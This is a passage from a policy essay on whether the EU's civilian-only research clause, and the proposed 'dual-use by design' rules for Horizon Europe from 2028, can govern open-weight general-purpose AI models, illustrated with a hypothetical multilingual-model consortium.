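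Separating models is the least convincing of the measures once the weights are public, because a defence laboratory on the same campus can download the model like anyone else. Separating staff does more. The people who trained a model know which data caused trouble and why some versions failed, and much of this never appears in a paper. A rule that kept the civilian team from advising the defence laboratory would withhold that knowledge, which a contractor would pay for.

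Separate infrastructure could also help protect a consortium's servers from attack in wartime. Under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns that it is unclear how this applies to models, data and computing centres with both civilian and military users. A consortium that ran a hosted service for an army in wartime could therefore risk having its servers targeted, which is much more serious than breaching its grant agreement. If the army ran its own copy of the weights, the consortium's servers would not be involved.

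Separating civilian from military work requires two computing clusters and two sets of engineers. A large university might be able to afford this, but a small department with one cluster would have to choose which kind of work to do.

Disclosing military funding is comparatively easy. Foreign partners could check whether a laboratory had taken military money before joining it, and students could do so before applying. Disclosure would not reveal who later downloads a model. It also depends on institutions keeping their word, and according to the paper, many have quietly moved away from earlier declarations of independence. A funder could address this by making disclosure a duty under the grant that lasts for some years after the project, as the duty to exploit results already does.

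The paper suggests only that institutions could consider review boards, modelled on those for biosafety and research on human subjects. The existing boards matter because an experiment cannot go ahead without their approval. A board that only gave advice on military uses would be much weaker, and one with a veto would need a workable test for what to block. If the test were whether an army could use the result, the board would have to block nearly every capable model.

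A board would be most useful at two points that the EU's ethics review largely doesn't cover. Before release, it could compare an open download with gated access or a hosted service and record the reasons for the choice. After the project, it could review any new contract for the same team to adapt the model. Both are specific decisions by the board's own institution, which are easier to judge than what strangers will do with the model.

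### If the army can use another model anyway

According to the substitution objection, all this effort achieves very little. If the consortium withheld its model, the contractor could build its tool on EuroLLM, Apertus or a stronger open-weight model from a company. The army would get much the same tool, while job centres would get a worse or later service.

The strength of the objection depends on the gap between the consortium's model and the next best one. For summarising reports in English or French, the gap is probably close to zero. It could be larger for a language that companies neglect. If the consortium had collected the only good training text in a minority language spoken near a border, an army that listened to radio traffic there might gain a lot from the model. Even then, the advantage would last only until someone else trained a better model.

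The objection is also a problem for people who use it to defend full openness. If other models are good enough for the army, they may be good enough for job centres too, which makes it less clear why the public should pay for a new one. Funders usually reply that their model offers something the others lack, such as better coverage of European languages, but an army might want that too. Funders could argue that their model's advantage matters mainly to civilians, for instance because public offices need to know where the training data came from and armies care less.

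Defenders of civilian-only clauses can accept that armies have substitutes and still reject the conclusion. They may argue that a clause is meant to keep an institution from being complicit in military work, rather than to limit which tools armies can get. A doctor who refuses to take part in an execution usually sees a point in refusing even if another doctor will agree to do it. CERN's Convention is easiest to understand this way.

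This reply is sound, but it changes what the consortium has to do. Releasing weights to everyone involves the consortium only distantly in what a contractor does with them, because the consortium gives that contractor no special help and may not know the contractor exists. If the consortium advises the contractor on fine-tuning, it is closely involved, even though the contractor could have hired someone else. A complicity clause should therefore focus more on staff time, contracts and unpublished data than on whether the weights are open.

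Oddly, it also makes a consortium responsible for known military use of a model it hosts, but not of one whose weights it publishes. Once the weights are public, the consortium has no continuing relationship with an army that uses them. A host answers every request and has the power to refuse, so if it learns that an account belongs to an army, it takes part in the army's work each time it answers.

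Critics may reply that the consortium could then avoid responsibility for military use by publishing everything and not asking who downloads it. That objection is fair if the consortium expects a particular military user and chooses an open release to avoid dealing with that user, but weaker if it publishes to serve town halls and researchers and would have done so even if no army were interested.

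### Published techniques

Suppose the consortium also discovers a way to train a multilingual model with half the usual computing power, and describes it in a paper. The consortium can't effectively restrict access to the idea, because reviewers, conference audiences and readers will all learn it, and any of them can explain it to someone else in a few minutes.

Provenance tests don't help either, because they look for signs that two models share an origin. A contractor that used the published method with its own data and its own random starting weights would have a new model, and a good test would correctly show that it was unrelated to the consortium's. Similar methods wouldn't prove copying, since another team might have had the same idea.

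A funder can therefore control a technique only by deciding whether to pay for the research and whether to let the team publish it. Secrecy would have serious drawbacks for a civilian project, because the team would lose peer review and other civilian researchers would lose access to the method. If the team had used LUMI, secrecy would also conflict with the host's terms, which require results to be public unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

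Publishing the technique also makes withholding the weights less effective. Training the consortium's model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, someone following the consortium's recipe would need about 4.4 million chip-hours, or nearly $9 million. That might deter a small contractor but is unlikely to deter a defence ministry. The new technique cuts the cost to about $4.4 million for any user, including hospital networks and armies.

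## Whether to replace the clause with dual use by design

In January 2024, nearly two years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission published a white paper on public support for research with dual-use potential. It set out three options for the years after Horizon Europe:

- keep separate civil and defence programmes but link them better
- drop the exclusive civil focus in selected parts of the next research programme
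- create a separate fund for dual-use research

EU lawmakers have since adopted a small version of the second option within the current programme. National governments want to make dual use a principle of the whole programme from 2028.

### The exception for start-ups

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted Regulation 2025/2653 in December 2025 to direct more of the EU budget towards defence. The regulation keeps the civil-focus rule for most of Horizon Europe but makes two exceptions for the EIC Accelerator, the fund for start-ups and other small companies that was at the centre of the dispute over Israeli firms.

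One exception covers the Accelerator's ordinary grants and investments, which "may include potential dual-use applications, while advancing civilian application use". A company that makes drones for inspecting power lines can now name an army as an intended customer, but the drone still needs a civilian use.

The other exception covers a scheme that buys shares in growing companies that can't yet attract enough private investment. This support "may include innovation in critical defence technologies", and the company has to foster dual-use innovation only "where appropriate", so a company that makes nothing but military drones could qualify.

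A dual-use project has a civilian aim as well as a military one, unlike a defence-only project. People often discuss dual-use and defence research as if they were the same, but someone could reasonably want a civil research programme to pay for dual-use projects and not defence-only ones.

The lawmakers said they included defence companies because the European Defence Fund and a related investment facility did not offer direct equity investment to companies that wanted to grow. They called the change a "targeted exception" for the current budget period and wrote that it did not prejudge the rules for the next one.

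The Regulation also restricts who can take part. Defence support is only for companies in the EU, Ukraine, and countries such as Norway that belong to the European Economic Area and are associated with Horizon Europe. Companies controlled by other countries need security guarantees approved by their host state. An Israeli or British company therefore can't get this support, whatever it makes. For dual-use projects, the Commission can choose to exclude companies from some or all associated countries.

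The European Parliament described the aim as "controlled support for dual-use research" in its summary of the committee report on the Regulation. The Left group tabled an amendment to reject the proposal, according to a note on the vote by the Council of the EU, but the amendment failed.

In June 2026 the EU launched a €100 million call for defence companies that want to grow (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026). That is about 0.1% of the €86.1 billion budget to which the civil-focus rule originally applied.

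Another provision, which could matter more to a research consortium, lets the European Defence Fund support a project that already has money from another EU programme, as long as the two contributions don't cover the same costs. Each contribution follows its own programme's rules. In the running example, Horizon Europe could pay to train the multilingual model for public services, and the Fund could pay to adapt it for intelligence reports. The civil-focus rule would determine which budget paid for which task, but would not keep the consortium out of military work.

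### The proposals for 2028 to 2034

The next programme, often called FP10, would also be called Horizon Europe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would give it €175 billion and drop the exclusive civil focus. The proposed articles on general principles, excluded activities and ethics do not require research to be civilian. The list of activities the EU would not fund includes reproductive cloning but not military research.

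The Commission writes in its explanatory memorandum that the programme "may support dual-use actions". The memorandum is not part of the law, so these actions would be allowed because the law itself does not prohibit them. Defence-only research would mostly have its own programme under the European Competitiveness Fund, a planned merger of 14 existing funds. But the European Innovation Council (EIC), which runs the Accelerator, could also support "critical technologies with focus on defence applications".

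Research ministers debated dual use on 30 September 2025, using a discussion note attached to the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2025). They accepted dual-use projects "in a limited and reasoned way" and set conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. Research Commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva presented the Horizon Europe proposal to a European Parliament committee two weeks later. Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of 'Horizon Europe' 2028-2034 proposal* reports that dual use was among the members' concerns.

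The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed its position on 26 June 2026. It added a paragraph on "the Programme's dual-use by design approach" to the principles that apply to every part of the programme, according to the summary in its *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). It also kept the EIC's power to support defence-focused technology but capped the amount. Under the Commission's proposal, the part of the programme that contains the EIC would get about €38.8 billion. One percent of that would be about €388 million, nearly four times the budget of the 2026 defence call.

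Austria voted for the Council's position. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), it supported opening Horizon Europe to dual-use research but regretted that the programme would also fund research with an exclusively military focus. It wanted the European Competitiveness Fund to pay for that research instead, and admitted that it had not convinced the other governments.

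The Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its own position on 10 November 2026, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. It asked to raise the budget to €200 billion and to create a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The article does not mention dual use, so the vote alone is not evidence that the committee accepted the Council's principle.

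On the same day, the committee backed a larger Competitiveness Fund with new support for defence research (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back €30b budget increase*, 2026). A larger defence budget in that fund would weaken the case for funding defence-only research through Horizon Europe.

The full Parliament still has to approve the committee's position on the research programme. *Plenary round-up* (European Parliament Research, 2026) lists a debate on the next long-term budget among the highlights of the late-November session, but no vote on Horizon Europe. Talks between the Parliament and the Council can start only after the governments agree on their full mandate, including funding. The wording could therefore still change.

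| Rule or proposal | Wording on military use | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe, 2021 | "an exclusive focus on civil applications" | Main programme |
| Amendment, December 2025 | "may include potential dual-use applications, while advancing civilian application use" | Ordinary Accelerator support |
| Amendment, December 2025 | "may include innovation in critical defence technologies" | Accelerator's scale-up investments |
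| Commission proposal, July 2025 | "may support dual-use actions" | Next programme |
| Council position, June 2026 | "dual-use by design approach" | Every part of the next programme |

### What "by design" could require

The Council's summary does not define "dual-use by design". On the weakest reading, the phrase would only permit applicants to include military aims. It could also instruct officials to consider military needs when they choose topics and write calls. On the strongest reading, it would require applicants to consider military uses, much as they must now consider ethics.

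These readings would affect a civilian laboratory very differently. If the principle only permits dual use, a team that builds software for hospitals can ignore it. If officials use it to choose topics, the team may find fewer calls that suit its work. If applicants have to plan for military uses, the team may have to explain why its software has none, or score lower than a competitor that proposes some.

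A limited exception also gives researchers more certainty. A university that joins a Horizon Europe project today can assume that the funded work is civil unless the call provides otherwise. Under a programme-wide dual-use principle, it would have to check every call and every partner's tasks. This would matter most to universities with their own civil clauses, which might have to leave a consortium if another member added a military task.

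### The case for change

The Commission wants to open the programme to dual-use projects, and research ministers accept this within limits. A new study for the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) makes a broader point: the EU's next long-term budget should give priority to dual-use technologies and to bringing them to market. European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) describes the study, which the panel was due to discuss on 26 November. The case for replacing the clause runs roughly like this:

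1. The division between civil and military technology is often artificial.
2. A civilian-only clause therefore wastes useful results.
3. Europe needs those results for its security.
4. Other safeguards can replace the clause.

#### An artificial division

The STOA study covered the possible civilian and military uses, 10 to 15 years ahead, of seven groups of technologies, including AI, biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum computing. The European Science-Media Hub cites drones and satellite communications as civilian innovations that quickly became military assets in Ukraine.

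This is good evidence that many technologies have both civilian and military uses, but the EU's intended-application test already allows for that. A project to find flood survivors differs from a project to find tanks, even if both use the same drone.

The proposed rules would also need this distinction. To apply the Council's cap, officials would have to decide which EIC projects focus on defence. A company wanting to avoid the cap would have a reason to describe a military product as dual use, much as EMERALD's applicants offered to reword their proposal. Officials would therefore still have to judge what applicants intend.

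#### Wasted results

According to the study, Europe is good at science but weak at turning it into products. Nadine Whelpton, who co-wrote it, says Europe has one of the highest concentrations of quantum researchers but holds about 10% of quantum patents, compared with about 49% for the United States. Biotechnology companies often move to the United States or China to grow.

These figures show a problem with commercialisation, but they don't show that civilian-only clauses cause it. A biotechnology company that moves to Boston to sell a cancer drug isn't moving because of a ban on military research. When asked for the main barrier, Whelpton named "risk capital at the scale-up stage", which the EU could provide without changing the rules for university research.

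More than 230 new defence-technology start-ups have formed in Europe since the invasion began, according to Commission figures cited in the same article. Most of them must have started while Horizon Europe was still entirely civil. The clause did not prevent such companies from forming, though more might have formed without it.

The clause can still hold back a company whose product has both civilian and military uses. Suppose a start-up has a working rescue drone and wants to test it with soldiers. Under the old rule, it would have had to find separate money for the military tests, apply again and perhaps wait a year, and it might have run out of money in the meantime. This is a good argument for the exception lawmakers made for the Accelerator.

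#### Security needs

The lawmakers who adopted the 2025 Regulation cited the threat from Russia to justify it and called for an "urgent and significant increase" in defence spending, including on research. Someone can accept both points and still ask why the money should come from the civil research programme, as Austria does for defence-only projects.

The usual answer is that the Defence Fund is inadequate. The 2025 Regulation's preamble says that existing programmes lack the necessary "scale, flexibility or speed". This is convincing for equity investment, which the Fund did not offer, but less so for ordinary research grants, which it already provides. If those grants are too small or too slow, the EU could enlarge the Fund or simplify its procedures. The 2025 Regulation itself made it easier for the Fund to support disruptive technologies.

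Supporters could reply that separate programmes make researchers do the same work twice. A laboratory that improves a sensor for ambulances and then for armoured vehicles may need two grants, two teams and two sets of reports. But this duplication is mainly a reason to coordinate the programmes better, the white paper's first option.

#### Safeguards instead of a clause

The Council's position includes a new article on research security that would let officials identify risks, restrict participation and set conditions on results. The Commission's proposal would also apply the Competitiveness Fund's rules on classified and sensitive information. The 2025 Regulation requires the Commission to monitor how it uses the Accelerator exceptions.

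Most of these safeguards are meant to keep sensitive work away from hostile states. Many supporters of civilian-only clauses want to keep universities out of military research, which those safeguards don't do. For example, an EU check on who owns the companies in a project doesn't address a physicist's objection to working on weapons.

The safeguards may also create new problems. René Repasi, the Social Democrat who leads the Parliament's work on the programme's implementing decision, told Science|Business that dual-use research could undermine openness, academic autonomy and efforts to simplify the programme. He expected confidentiality requirements, limits on researchers from outside the EU and more bureaucracy. Christian Ehler, the centre-right member who leads on the main regulation, has raised similar concerns.

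Supporters can answer that most projects would never face such restrictions. The Council's text keeps the principle that research should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary", and the 2025 Regulation leaves the participation rules for purely civilian activities unchanged. This answer works well for a few special calls, where officials can separate civilian from dual-use projects, but less well for a programme in which every project is supposed to be dual use by design.

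Some universities do not oppose dual use, and CESAER sees it partly as a strategic pathway. But an institution that welcomes military applications of some research may still want to know which of its projects have them.

#### An argument from honesty

Another argument for change applies even if no results are wasted. The current rule gives applicants a reason to hide military plans, because being open about the defence market can make a proposal fail, as EMERALD's did. If applicants could admit to military aims without losing their chance of a grant, reviewers and partners would know more about the project.

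This advantage depends on how the new rules treat civilian projects. If reviewers reward military potential, applicants will have a reason to exaggerate it, and the EU could end up replacing one kind of misleading proposal with another. For example, a team developing translation software for hospitals might add a paragraph about battlefield medicine that it does not intend to act on.

### Which arguments depend on general-purpose AI?

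The arguments about security and investment would be much the same without AI. A maker of batteries or satellites may also need money to grow, and armies may want its products. The objection that confidentiality can harm international research applies to many other fields too.

The argument that civilian and military research are artificially divided is stronger for general-purpose models than for most other technologies. Reviewers can usually infer a drone project's purpose from its sensors, test sites and customers, but a project to train a general language model may offer none of these clues. Supporters of reform are right that reviewers learn little from the intended-application test in such cases.

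But the argument about wasted results is much weaker if the model's weights are public, because the army can already download the model. Two popular complaints about civilian-only clauses therefore contradict each other when applied to a published model: that the clause fails to keep the model from armies, and that it deprives armies of the model.

They can say that the clause stops the grant from paying for military development, such as fine-tuning, testing with soldiers and connecting the model to command systems. For a drone, such work may mean a new airframe and months of flight tests, but fine-tuning the consortium's language model takes days on one server. Secure installation and testing would cost more, but an army would probably want to control and pay for these anyway.

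General-purpose AI also makes the proposed safeguards harder to apply. If "dual use" means that an army could use a technology, nearly every capable model qualifies, and officials might restrict foreign partners or publication in projects that have no military aim. If it means that the applicants intend a military application, most of these projects would escape the restrictions, but officials would again have to judge intentions.

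The wish for independence from foreign suppliers is partly specific to AI. Customers can lose access to a hosted model quickly, as they did in June 2026 when a US export order led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers. European armies therefore have a good reason to want models they can run themselves. But the civil-focus rule already lets the EU pay for strong open-weight models, as it did with EuroLLM, and armies can download them. The need for independence is thus a reason to fund more European models, whether or not the EU drops the clause.

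### What would change for the consortium?

The proposed rules would make little difference to the original project in the running example, but they would allow the consortium to add military work:

| What happens | Current Horizon Europe | Proposals for 2028 to 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| The consortium trains a model for job centres and municipal offices | Allowed | Allowed |
| It adds tests with army intelligence analysts to the same grant | Barred | Possible, depending on the call |
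| It applies to build only a military intelligence tool | Barred, but may suit the European Defence Fund | Mainly a matter for the European Competitiveness Fund |
| The software company develops a military version after the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| A contractor downloads the published weights | Outside the grant agreement | Outside the grant agreement |

The December 2025 exception does not help the consortium as a whole, because the Accelerator funds single companies. The software company could apply alone if it is small enough. It could seek ordinary support for a summarising tool with civilian and military customers, or a scale-up investment in a military product. Its university partners would still have to follow the civil-focus rule in the joint project.

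From 2028 the consortium could invite the defence contractor to join and carry out its own military task. A contractor can already join a civil project, but only to do civil work. Under the Commission's proposal, partners would have to share the results and existing know-how that the others needed for their tasks or to bring a product to market. The contractor could therefore get unpublished training data and advice from the people who built the model, which are worth more to it than another copy of the public weights.

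A military task could also make the project less open. The consortium might have to leave out a Swiss university or keep some results confidential. It could probably still publish the general model and withhold the version trained on army documents. But if officials treated the general model as sensitive too, civilian users such as job centres could lose access to its weights.

The consortium would also face more pressure to find users. Beneficiaries already have to try to exploit their results. Under the proposal, if they had not done so within a given period, the Commission could require them to use support services or other tools of its choice. They would not be obliged to sell to an army, but if a defence company were the only interested buyer, they could not cite a civilian-only limit as a reason to refuse.

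A consortium could still commit to civilian work in its proposal and partnership agreement, but the funder would no longer require it. If the software company later wanted to add an army as a test user, the universities would have to rely on that agreement or their own civil clauses to refuse.

The Commission could still offer civilian-only calls. Its proposal lets it set extra eligibility conditions for particular projects and attach obligations to their results, so it could require a civil focus for a public-service model. It could also extend that requirement beyond the end of the grant, which the current clause doesn't do. But under the new programme, civilian-only calls would be the exception rather than the default, as they are now, and a strong version of dual use by design could make them hard to justify.
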